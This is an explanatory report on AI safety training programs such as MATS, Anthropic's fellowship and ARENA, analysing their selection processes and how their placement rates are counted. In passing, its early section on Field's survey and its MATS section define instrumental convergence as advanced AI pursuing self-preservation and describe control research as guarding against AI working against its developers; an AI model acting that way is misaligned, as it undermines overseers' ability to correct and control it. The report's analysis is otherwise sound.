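# Alignment training programs and lab fellowships as routes into frontier lab safety teams

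## What these programs are and how to read a placement rate

Alignment training programs and lab fellowships are periods of supervised research or teaching, usually a few weeks to a few months long, that people take to move into AI safety work. Since about 2021 they have become a regular way into the safety teams of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of the evidence on how well the programs place people in these teams comes from the programs and the labs themselves. They report it as percentages, and similar percentages often measure different things.

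A safety team is a group inside a lab whose stated job is to make models behave as their developers intend, or to find out when they don't. Alignment researchers look for training methods that give a model the aims its developers want. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. Others test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or try to break its safeguards before a hostile user does. When Anthropic advertised its fellowship, it listed scalable oversight as one research area and described it as techniques to keep very capable models helpful and honest even as they surpass people in some domains.

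Much of a lab's other technical staff does capabilities work, which is mainly meant to make models more powerful. The standard example is pretraining, the first long stage of training on huge amounts of data. Capabilities work sometimes overlaps with safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Anyone who counts "safety jobs" at a lab has to decide whether to include work that does both.

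### Why universities supplied few recruits

Alignment had hardly any equivalent of the statistics departments from which a lab can hire statisticians, and the evidence suggests that many machine learning academics did not know the subject well enough to teach it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 graduate students, published authors and other people with machine learning experience, about two thirds of them academic researchers. Among the academics, 63% had at most heard of scalable oversight, and 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but people already interested in AI safety were probably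 more likely to reply, which would make the academics look more familiar with these ideas than they were.

Academics typically needed to learn the safety ideas. The safety researchers in Field's sample (about ten people, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge) knew less than the others about some standard machine learning concepts, so some of them needed more engineering.

Universities were also short of teachers for AI of any kind. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports a survey in which 95% of respondents named a lack of available faculty as the top obstacle to teaching more AI, and only 34% had offered more than two distinct undergraduate AI courses in the 2023–24 academic year. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found little evidence in an earlier report that the movement of AI experts into industry had distorted the academic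 job market, although people often blame the shortage on labs hiring professors away. CSET was also not certain that the teaching gap existed, but thought the signs justified a closer look.

Limited access to models may also have mattered. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that a shortage of specialists and limited access to advanced systems may both hold research back. None of these sources counts how many graduates left university ready for a safety team, so the evidence that universities supplied few of them is indirect. Anthropic said it started its own fellowship because many capable engineers and researchers wanted to do safety research but were unsure how to switch, which is consistent with that evidence.

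### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Part of it prioritizes catastrophic risk from AI, on the grounds that such a disaster would outweigh most other harms and few people work on preventing it. Its student groups, conferences, online forums and career advisers have sent people towards AI safety for years. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a post on the movement's main forum, traces the route from a university group or a podcast, through an EA conference or a call with a careers adviser, to the mentored programs. The movement's own website carried a listing for one of these programs, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. "EA-adjacent" describes anyone whom effective altruist or rationalist networks reached, funded or recruited, including people who arrive by this route. Rationalists are an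 overlapping community that grew up around the forum LessWrong and its interest in clear reasoning and AI risk. An EA-adjacent person may not identify with effective altruism or share its priorities. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* complains that many of the people whom research programs accept do not care very much about reducing existential risk.

### Four kinds of program

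The programs differ most usefully in who employs the participant and whose computers the participant works on.

In an independent mentored program, an organisation outside the labs selects and funds the participants and pairs them with experienced researchers, some of whom work at labs and supervise on the side. The largest is MATS, which describes itself as an educational research nonprofit. It advertised its autumn 2026 program with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller research groups. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, lists skills, contacts and what it calls career capital as the benefits that help participants get a job. Career capital is mostly a finished paper and, to a lesser degree, a line on a CV. A mentor from a lab can also tell a hiring manager how the participant works, after watching them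 for weeks.

In a lab-funded fellowship, the lab's money and researchers support people who remain outsiders. The Anthropic Fellows Program is the main case. In its 2024 announcement, Anthropic told applicants they would not officially be employees and that every project would use publicly available models. It softened this slightly in a later posting, saying that fellows would "primarily" use external infrastructure. In another posting, it named a third-party partner as the employer. This complicates the idea that what outsiders mainly lack is access to a lab's systems, because fellows get supervision and a computing budget but do their research mostly with tools that a well-funded outsider could also use.

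A residency makes the participant an employee from the first day. OpenAI set up its residency in 2022 as a route to a permanent job, with residents earning full salaries and working on the company's active projects. In its 2026 posting, OpenAI still described them as full-time employees inside research teams. The program looks for people from outside AI, and *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) gave physics and neuroscience as typical backgrounds. This kind of residency is more like a long trial period than a course. It also serves the whole lab, so a resident who stays on may never work on safety.

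Skills bootcamps come earlier in a career and mostly teach. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs one in London that lasts about a month. Its 2026 course covered neural networks, the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the design of model evaluations, and ended with a short project. Many participants go on to another program before they look for a job. ARENA reports that its alumni have become MATS scholars and engineers at safety organisations. Counting jobs a month after a bootcamp would therefore miss much of what the bootcamp is for.

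A program's name is a poor guide to what it is. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), MATS now runs a salaried "residency" for researchers with their own long-term agendas, and Anthropic has opened one for established technical leaders. Neither resembles OpenAI's residency, which is for newcomers. "Fellow" has also broadened in meaning. Anthropic's fellowship began with safety research alone, but by September 2026 it also had tracks in machine learning performance, reinforcement learning and economics, as USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) shows.

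### Three rates and four questions

A *placement rate* is the share of a stated group of participants who hold a stated kind of job at a stated time. An *offer rate* is the share of participants to whom the host lab offered a job, and a *joining rate* is the share who took a job there. For the same group and the same jobs, the joining rate can never be higher than the offer rate, and the difference between them is the share who declined. Participants in a residency already work at the lab, so for them "joining" has to mean staying on in a regular post.

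The first thing to check in a placement rate is the denominator, which might be everyone who enrolled, everyone who finished, or only those who answered a survey. ARENA surveyed the people who completed its 2026 course, which left out a participant who had dropped out partway. Other figures use a company's staff as the denominator. When OpenAI announced its residency, it gave the number of people it had hired through earlier schemes and the share of its technical staff they made up. That share is a fair measure of how much the company relied on the schemes, but it can't be used to estimate a participant's chance of getting a job because it leaves out how many people took part.

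A placement rate also depends on which jobs it counts. "Works in AI safety" can include a job at a nonprofit or government institute, a doctorate, or a few months of independent research on a grant. "Works at a frontier lab" can include pretraining and sales. The narrowest category, a job on a lab's safety team, is directly relevant to whether a program leads to those teams, and it usually gives the smallest number.

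A placement rate depends on when it is measured. Many participants are still interviewing on the last day of a program, and some have left the field three years later. It also matters when participants received their offers. At the end of its 2026 course, ARENA reported that some participants had confirmed full-time safety jobs, but noted that all of those offers predated the course. Without that note, a reader would naturally have credited the jobs to the bootcamp.

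Finally, a placement rate depends on who did the counting. A lab knows from its own records whom it hired, while an independent program has to ask its alumni or search for them online, then decide from a job title whether someone's work is safety work. Both have reason to want a high rate because they compete for applicants, and independent programs also need donors. Outside checks are scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring and training in the field, calls fellowships the default way in for researchers but finds little information on what share of participants go on to careers in AI safety.

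Anthropic has published the share of fellows "from past cohorts" who later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. The group is participants in earlier cohorts, the job is safety work at one lab, and the source is the employer. Only the follow-up period is imprecise, because fellows from older cohorts have had longer to be hired than those who have just finished.

### One cohort, three percentages

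Suppose a program takes 100 people and all of them finish. A year later it emails them all a survey, and 60 reply.

| Situation after one year | Participants | Of whom answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team at a frontier lab | 20 | 17 |
| Other job at a frontier lab | 20 | 6 |
| Safety work elsewhere | 40 | 31 |
| Neither | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The program can accurately describe the same people on the same day in three ways. It can report that 80% of surveyed alumni work in AI safety, because 48 of the 60 people who replied do safety work of some kind (17 + 31). It can report that 40% of participants work at frontier labs, by adding the first two rows. Or it can report that 20% work on a frontier lab's safety team.

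The 80% figure is the most likely to mislead, even when labeled. Among all 100 participants, 60% work in safety. The survey figure is higher because 48 of the 60 participants in safety work replied, but only 12 of the other 40 did. An outsider who sees only the survey can't recover the 60%, but can calculate limits on it if the program publishes its response rate. The true share is 48% if none of the 40 people who didn't reply work in safety, and 88% if all of them do.

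The 40% figure has a different weakness, because half of the people it counts have lab jobs outside the safety teams, and some of them may be doing capabilities work. That may not matter to an applicant who wants to work at a lab in any role, but a donor who paid for the program to strengthen safety teams would want the two groups reported separately.

Suppose one lab had hosted the cohort and offered jobs to 30 of the 100. If 18 accepted and the other 12 went to a rival lab, a nonprofit or a university, the offer rate is 30% and the joining rate is 18%. If 10 of the 18 joined the lab's safety team, the joining rate for safety jobs is 10%.

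## How MATS selects, matches and trains its fellows

MATS began in late 2021 as a pilot with no open applications and about five participants, including Ryan Kidd, now its co-executive director. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2026, he recalled that participants were nominated from an introductory AI safety course. He credited Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang with founding the program. Zhang soon left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Warlop left shortly after. Kidd has led strategy since about mid-2022 and runs MATS with Christian Smith.

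The program started under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford faculty and students concerned with threats to humanity's survival. People called it SERI MATS, a name that still appears in forum discussions, such as a comment under *Picking mentors for research programmes*. A couple of years after the pilot, Kidd and Smith set up a separate nonprofit because, Kidd said, MATS had grown too big for its fiscal sponsor. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the letters now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security.

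The fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24, had 63 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for that summer, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort so far. MATS added its first autumn program in 2026 as part of what it described as a shift to three fellowships a year.

### Who chooses the mentors

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows, and far more researchers want to mentor than it can support. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected a cohort of 80. It therefore has to decide which mentors to accept and how many fellows each gets.

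MATS chooses its mentors mainly by surveying a mentor selection committee, which Kidd described as 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations. The committee rates everyone who applies to mentor, and its ratings are therefore the main influence on which research agendas fellows work on. MATS then adjusts the result with some minimum requirements and what Kidd called diversity picks, because he thinks the committee as a whole may be biased in some ways.

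The committee's ratings of mentors affect how much of the program goes to governance research, which studies how governments and companies could control AI. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the committee has tended to rate governance mentors relatively low, even though many of its members work on governance themselves. At the time of the interview, governance made up about 10% of the program, a share that Kidd said had hardly changed in two years. Evaluations of models accounted for 27%, interpretability for 26%, and oversight and control for 18%. (Control research looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its developers.) Kidd explained that good governance research is harder to do and that there are more promising technical directions to pursue. He also pointed out that other fellowships already specialised in governance.

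MATS has deliberately used mentor selection to change its mix of research. Interpretability took up 44% of fellows' research in winter 2023–24, which MATS thought was too much. Its retrospective on that cohort announced a shift in research focus and an advisory board for choosing mentors. MATS also warned that a program of about 60 people, in a field with roughly 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally steer the whole field. Its cohorts are now about twice that size. If the people choosing mentors think an agenda is weak, it will get few trainees, however many applicants want to work on it. Labs whose agendas they favor can later hire people who have already spent months working on those agendas.

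### Applying

Applicants for the winter 2027 cohort, which runs from January 19 to April 10, first choose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as Theory or Biosecurity. The obvious choice for a software engineer with a little research experience is the Empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI models.

The first application form closed on September 6, 2026. MATS told applicants to expect two long answers of roughly 200 to 600 words each and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants also had to name two references, whom MATS contacts only if the application advances. They may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS says it monitors for this and may disqualify applicants who break the rule.

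Applicants to the empirical track who pass this stage take one or two standard assessments of their technical skills and "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good questions and notice when an approach isn't working. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who pass can then apply to as many streams within the track as they like, each with one or more mentors and a research agenda. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors.

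Mentors review the applications to their own streams and often add interviews or tests. Kidd prefers tests that resemble the job. He gave the example of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research problem and present what they find. Mentors rank the applicants they want, applicants rank the streams they want, and MATS uses both rankings to match them. The engineer will get at most one offer, in early to mid-November.

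Selection used to be much less centralised. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant for the summer 2024 cohort who interviewed with 12 of its 40 mentors, was accepted by five, and turned them all down for another opportunity. The applicant later learned that this was an unusual number. Still, five mentors had spent time choosing someone who didn't join, and a central review can at least spare mentors from reading hundreds of applications each.

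### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The first cohort with a central review was summer 2026. The most detailed account of it is a set of 31 analyses from May 2026 on a website separate from MATS's own. The analyses are unsigned, and MATS's authorship is unconfirmed. They draw on application records, mentors' evaluations of fellows and an alumni survey, and they recommend changes to the next round of selection, so they are probably internal work by or for MATS. One of them, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives these figures:

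| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS accepted 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%. The other 63 people on the ranked lists went on a waiting list. In winter 2023–24, MATS had accepted 15% of 429 applicants, so applications had grown about fivefold in two and a half years while places had only doubled.

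The rate agrees with the selection rate of about 4–7% that MATS gives in its advice to applicants. For the preceding cohort, Kidd said MATS accepted 4% or 5% of everyone who submitted the first form, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular streams. He suggested that applicants focus on the 7%, but the lower figure is more relevant to someone who hasn't applied yet.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the same analyses, reports that "~600" people reached the mentor stage, rather than 804. That figure refers to the Empirical track, which sent 638 people to mentors. The written commentary is less reliable than the counts. It reports better pass rates for the Compute Infrastructure track than for the Empirical track at most stages, but the accompanying table shows worse rates at every stage.

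Software did much of the early reading. A large language model screened the first applications and removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A language model then scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and for the Empirical track these scores went into a formula:

Overall score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

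The system multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose the engineer's marks out of ten are 8 for research, 6 for machine learning, 9 for software, 7 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills. The technical execution score is then 7.1. The overall score is about 7.4 with directly relevant experience and about 5.8 with distant experience. This 1.6-point difference is more than the whole soft-skills component can add.

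MATS says that it welcomes people from all backgrounds and doesn't require experience in AI safety. Both statements are true of who can apply, but under this formula a good researcher from a distant field started well behind. People with lower scores could still reach the mentors in three other ways, which *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes.

### How well selection predicts performance

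The same analyses compare what MATS knew about applicants with how mentors later rated those who became fellows. The most striking result concerns the coding tests MATS had used, from a company called CodeSignal. In three cohorts, the scores predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 70–78% of the time. But *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the scores had about zero correlation with mentors' ratings during the program.

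The overview recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only the people who got in, and MATS had already turned away many of the low scorers. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. A test can screen out people who can't program even if it doesn't help rank those who can. MATS still gives Empirical applicants a coding assessment, though possibly a different one.

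The recorded features of an application together predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better than the coding test alone, explaining 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive cohorts. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* had data on only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, and it describes fine distinctions among the strongest applicants as largely guesswork. The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors scored fellows on several qualities, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that a mentor's overall impression influenced all of them.

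References from people at AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references did, which favours applicants who already know someone in the field. Streams working on control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills, while interpretability streams gave more to mathematics and research skills. Many of the applicants MATS rejects late in the process are probably about as able as some of those it accepts.

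### The main program

If the engineer gets in, the winter program will be 12 weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London, with housing, travel and weekday meals paid for. The stipend is $1,600 a week, or $40 an hour, for a total of $19,200. MATS paid the same hourly rate in summer 2023 but later cut it to $30 to fund about 18 more people.

MATS has quickly increased its computing budgets for fellows. In summer 2026, it offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. For winter 2027, the application page lists a computing budget of $24,000, while MATS's announcement lists up to $8,000 a month for non-technical streams and up to $16,000 a month for technical ones. These figures agree if the $24,000 covers three months at the lower rate, in which case an Empirical fellow could have up to $48,000. Fellows have to justify what they spend, and Kidd said in the interview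 that most used far less than the $12,000 then on offer. Fellows are not employees. Kidd described their stipends as grants from a third party, and MATS tells fellows they may owe tax on them.

The first weeks differ by stream. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a stream run by a group of mentors at Anthropic, which opens with a session where researchers pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and the researcher who pitched it normally becomes the main mentor. In the equivalent stream in summer 2026, researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, also pitched projects. A cybersecurity stream assigns the direction of the project and leaves the tactics to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows choose almost any project within the subject but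 warns them that he won't debug their code.

Mentors are supposed to meet each fellow for at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported spending two hours a week with their mentor. This isn't much for someone new to research, so MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and stalled work.

The research manager's job grew out of a trial in autumn 2023, when a MATS staff member began checking in each week with all of one Anthropic mentor's fellows and sending him a report. Before that, staff helped fellows but usually didn't talk to their mentors. MATS noted that fellows may hide problems from a mentor who will later decide whether to recommend them, and a research manager gives them someone else to tell. In winter 2023–24, fellows estimated that this support had increased how much they got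 done by 14% on average, but there was no comparison group.

About halfway through, fellows write a research plan. In winter 2023–24, they had to identify a risk from AI, explain how their research might reduce it, and set out a project for doing so. Ten former fellows marked the plans, and many fellows reused their plans in grant applications. At the end, fellows present their results to people from the wider AI safety community at a symposium. They used to give ten-minute talks, but the summer 2025 event had ten spotlight talks and a poster session for everyone's projects.

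### The extension and the job search

Twelve weeks is often too short to finish a paper, so most fellows apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months. The decision depends heavily on the mentor's endorsement. In a post for applicants, MATS (2026) says it also uses a double-blind review of the work fellows submitted during the main program. About 80% of those who apply for the extension get it, and about 75% of all fellows continue. If both figures describe the same cohorts, roughly 94% of fellows apply.

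Fellows on the extension work more independently and receive $7,680 a month, so someone who stayed for the full year would get about $111,000 in stipends over the whole program. MATS now arranges this funding itself. In winter 2023–24, most fellows had to apply to an outside grantmaker, and 30 of the 42 who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund were funded. The extension accounts for about 60% of fellows' total time at MATS.

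It also gives the engineer time to publish something before applying for jobs. Kidd said that completing MATS without a strong result is often not enough to get hired. At the end of the winter 2023–24 main program, fellows chose their publication record more often than any other remaining obstacle to a career in AI safety, followed by funding.

MATS also asked that cohort's mentors about their fellows' prospects. Mentors assessed 56 of the 63 fellows and marked which of several outcomes each one "could achieve in the next year if they wanted to". According to MATS, mentors thought 77% could get a paper into a top conference, 41% (23 fellows) could receive a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 16% could found a new AI safety organisation. The share of the whole cohort judged able to get a lab safety job offer would be between 37% and 48%, depending on how mentors would have rated the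 seven fellows they didn't assess.

The 41% reflects mentors' judgments of ability, not the share of fellows who received offers or took jobs. Mentors who worked on safety teams would have had a good idea of the hiring standard, but they were assessing people they had chosen and trained, which probably made them generous. A fellow could also be one of the 23 even if no team had a vacancy or the fellow didn't want to work at a lab.

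## Where MATS alumni went to work

Most MATS alumni who answer the program's surveys work on AI safety in some way. MATS usually reports one total for the whole field, so the number who work on a frontier lab's safety team is much less clear. Its best employment figures for the early years come from a 2024 survey of alumni of the first four cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2023.

Seventy-two alumni replied, a response rate of 46%. MATS published their answers as percentages, which convert to small numbers of people:

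| Current work | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% | 21 |
| Working or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |
| Anything else | about 21% | 15 |

The 78% that people quote from this survey combines alignment jobs with independent research. It fairly describes how many respondents were doing alignment work, but it overstates how many had been hired, because more than a third of the 78% were independent researchers, who typically live on grants and have no employer. The remaining 35 people had a job or an internship, which could have been at a lab, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. The figure does not separate interns from permanent staff.

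The survey also found that 54% of respondents (39 people) had got past the first round of interviews for a job since MATS. Among those who gave details, 64% accepted a job. If all 39 gave details, 35% of respondents found work this way. That figure would not include anyone who got a job without a formal interview.

### The alumni who didn't reply

If 72 people were 46% of those surveyed, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them didn't reply. The share of all alumni in alignment work therefore depends on what those 85 were doing. With *q* as the share of non-respondents in alignment work:

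Share of all alumni in alignment work = (56 + 85*q*) ÷ 157

The share of surveyed alumni who worked on alignment is between 36% (if none of the non-respondents did) and 90% (if all of them did). The survey's figure of 78% is correct only if non-respondents were as likely to work on alignment as respondents.

Alumni who didn't respond were probably less likely to be working in alignment. Someone who left for an ordinary software job has little reason to fill in a form about their alignment career, and may have stopped reading email from MATS. Busy researchers at labs might not have replied either, which could partly offset this bias. The true share would be 63% if half of the non-respondents worked in alignment, and would fall below half only if fewer than about 27% of them did. So a majority of the early alumni probably stayed in alignment, at least for a while, but the 78% among respondents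 is likely too high for the whole group.

The same calculation gives a lower figure for jobs. The 35 respondents with an alignment job or internship were 22% of all alumni, and any higher figure would require guessing about the alumni who didn't respond.

MATS said in 2024 that it was tracing where all its alumni work. A complete list would mostly solve the non-response problem, because online profiles usually show where people work even if they don't answer a survey. It would also let MATS report the labs separately from other employers. Since then, the claims MATS has made to attract applicants have given an overall percentage and a list of employers, but not the number of alumni at each.

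### A cohort that wanted lab jobs

Fifty of the winter 2023–24 MATS fellows applied for the program's extension, and 36 took part in it from April 1 to July 25, 2024. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them.

Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and succeeded. Several had tried and failed, and at least one who had wanted a lab job was unemployed. One fellow joined a frontier lab in a technical role, but not to work on safety.

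The broader results were better. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and another four were doing some safety-related work. Six were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs, so most of those still in the field were not employed by a lab, nonprofit or institute. One had co-founded Decode Research, a new safety organisation. Three had not found a paid position, which MATS called a partial failure of how it prepared people to leave the programme.

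It is unclear how many of this small group found jobs at established organisations. MATS reported 6% (one person) at technical safety organisations in its summary, but about 17% (three people) at "established orgs" further down. The larger figure may include the fellow at the frontier lab, or people at other employers that don't specialise in safety.

Towards the end of the extension, 16 fellows answered another survey about their plans. Almost all wanted to join an existing organisation, but most worried that they weren't technically ready. They mentioned the small number of jobs and the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs asked for. Some also had visa problems. Most of the 16 had spent the extension in London, and several fellows from outside the United States saw few opportunities beyond the San Francisco Bay Area. A lab's safety team might therefore have had no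 easy way to employ a fellow where the work was, even if it wanted to hire them.

These results look much worse than the mentors' assessments of the same cohort. MATS reported that mentors thought 41% of the fellows assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team, but they were judging ability, not predicting who would get a job. The follow-up would also have missed fellows whom a lab hired straight after the main program, because they would have had no reason to apply for the extension.

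Eighteen people are too few to rule out a modest success rate. Even if all 18 had wanted lab jobs and each had a 15% chance of getting one, the chance that none of them would get one is about 1 in 20. But the follow-up does make it unlikely that labs were quickly hiring large numbers of fellows from the extension.

Labs may have hired some of these alumni later. The follow-up came only about eight months after the main program, and MATS acknowledged that careers often take longer to settle. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* profiles Johannes Treutlein, who took part in summer 2022, started a PhD at Berkeley, and has worked on Anthropic's alignment stress-testing since 2024. A survey five months after his cohort finished would not have found him at a lab. By the time he joined a safety team, he also had some doctoral training.

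### What the 80% counts

When MATS advertised its winter 2026 program, it had trained more than 450 people. It told applicants that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organizations.

Only the first three are frontier labs. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and RAND is a policy research organisation. Redwood, METR and Apollo are smaller organisations that study AI systems or test them for dangerous behaviour. The claim would be true whether 15 or 150 of the 200 worked at frontier labs.

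MATS expected about 80 fellows in winter 2024–25 and had 98 in summer 2025. Subtracting both groups from 450 leaves about 270 people who could have graduated before 2025, so the 80% covers roughly 216. If the "200+" all come from this group, as the wording implies, they are nearly everyone MATS counts as working in the field. "And more" must then include many small employers, and perhaps some independent researchers.

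MATS said that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active. That would be about 27 people. Apollo is one of these start-ups and is also on the list of places that hired MATS fellows, so a few alumni work for other alumni.

The list on MATS's website is wider still. By September 2026 it included Meta, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and research groups at several universities. MATS describes it as a list of organisations that have hired alumni, so it may include employers whose alumni have since left. Joseph Bloom, from the winter 2023–24 cohort, now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. His job is a good result for MATS and for AI safety, and it counts towards the 80% but not towards a lab placement rate.

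The closest figure to an upper limit on the lab share comes from a comment under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a late-2025 post. The post's author, almost certainly Ryan Kidd, wrote that 22% of alumni were working on AI safety at for-profit companies. That would be about 60 people if he meant those who graduated before 2025, or about 100 if he meant everyone MATS had trained. The figure includes safety staff at start-ups such as Goodfire, an interpretability company, as well as at the labs, so the share on frontier labs' safety teams should be below 22%, perhaps well below it. A figure from an online argument is weaker evidence than a published list of employers, but unlike the 80% figure, it separates companies from the rest of the field.

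### From 80% to 75%

MATS repeated the 80% figure in two notices advertising its summer 2026 program. In one, it applied the figure only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. In the other, it put the number of fellows at 446 and soon afterward said, without that condition, that "about 80% of alumni" now worked directly in AI safety or security.

The shorter wording makes the claim much bigger, since 80% of about 270 people is about 216, while 80% of 446 is 357. The extra 140 or so would have to come from cohorts that had finished within the past year, and many people in those cohorts were still on the extension. MATS probably just shortened the sentence, but anyone who read only that version would think the program had placed far more people than MATS had claimed elsewhere.

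By September 2026, MATS had counted 631 participants since late 2021 and reported a lower figure, with 75% of alumni working in AI alignment, transparency and security. The fall could mean that alumni left the field, that MATS changed which jobs it counts, or that newer fellows have had less time to find work. If 80% of the earlier 446 were still in the field and MATS counted all 631 as alumni, about 63% of the 185 newcomers would have to be working in the field for the total to be 75%. That would be a reasonable result for people so close to finishing, and it wouldn't mean that older alumni were leaving.

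None of these figures shows that MATS has become better at placing people. In the discussion where he gave the 22% figure, Kidd wrote that placements, mentors' ratings and coding test scores had consistently improved, but said he had no plots ready. In the May 2026 overview of the selection analyses, the average mentor rating is between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten for every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026, and MATS's comparison showed no clear rise. Mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, and placements could have risen anyway. But the published share of alumni in the field has gone from 78% of survey respondents in 2024 to 80% and then 75%, and each figure covers a different group of people.

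### A table with too many lab jobs

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. One of the unsigned selection analyses breaks down 106 of them by cohort and includes a column for people at a "frontier lab", which seems to provide what is missing from MATS's public claims. In the table below, 4.0 is the summer 2023 cohort, 8.0 is summer 2025, and a number ending in .1 refers to the extension. The last column shows the minimum number of people who must have been in both categories for the percentages to be right.

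| Latest cohort | Respondents | AI safety organisation | Frontier lab | Must be in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 7 |
| 5.0 | 6 | 83% | 50% | 2 |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 100% | 91% | 10 |
| 6.1 | 12 | 100% | 67% | 8 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 100% | 80% | 8 |
| 7.1 | 20 | 90% | 70% | 12 |
| 8.0 | 15 | 100% | 87% | 13 |
| 8.1 | 18 | 94% | 100% | 17 |

The cohort figures add up to 86 of the 106 respondents (81%) at frontier labs. For that to be right, at least 81 respondents would have to be at both a frontier lab and an AI safety organisation. This is possible if someone on Anthropic's safety team counts as both, but 81% is far above any other frontier-lab share MATS has reported.

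Selective response could explain some of the difference. MATS warned that the survey was opt-in and attracted engaged and successful alumni, and people with impressive jobs may be more willing to report them. Kidd's 22% in safety work at companies, plus the roughly 2% he estimated were in capabilities work at frontier labs, comes to about 108 of 450 alumni. For selective response alone to produce the survey's 86 lab employees, about 80% of those 108 people would have had to reply, compared with about 6% of everyone else. The 80% would have to be even higher if any of the 108 worked at start-ups.

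The survey data list 31 of the 33 respondents from the summer 2025 cohort and its extension as frontier lab staff. But those fellows were still in the main program for much of the survey period, or had just moved to the extension, where MATS pays them a stipend. A few may already have had lab jobs, but more likely the column is mislabeled or recorded the employers of fellows' mentors. The analysts treated missing answers as "no", which would make the lab figures too low rather than too high.

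Little can be concluded from these percentages, as the row for 5.1 shows. Its 100% at frontier labs is four people. Some months earlier, MATS had contacted 18 fellows from the same extension and found only one at a frontier lab, working on something other than safety. Both results could be right if four of the 36 fellows had joined labs by late 2025 and all four answered the survey, but the 100% would still not cover the other 32.

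The written commentary doesn't match the table either. It puts "50–80%+" of respondents at AI safety nonprofits or companies, but the table gives between 83% and 100% for every cohort. Someone evidently changed a definition or made a mistake when writing up the data. According to the overview of the analyses, the survey should be treated as an upper limit on MATS's success. The lab column isn't useful even as an upper limit, because a limit of 100% excludes nothing and the column may not be counting lab jobs at all.

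### Alumni in capabilities work

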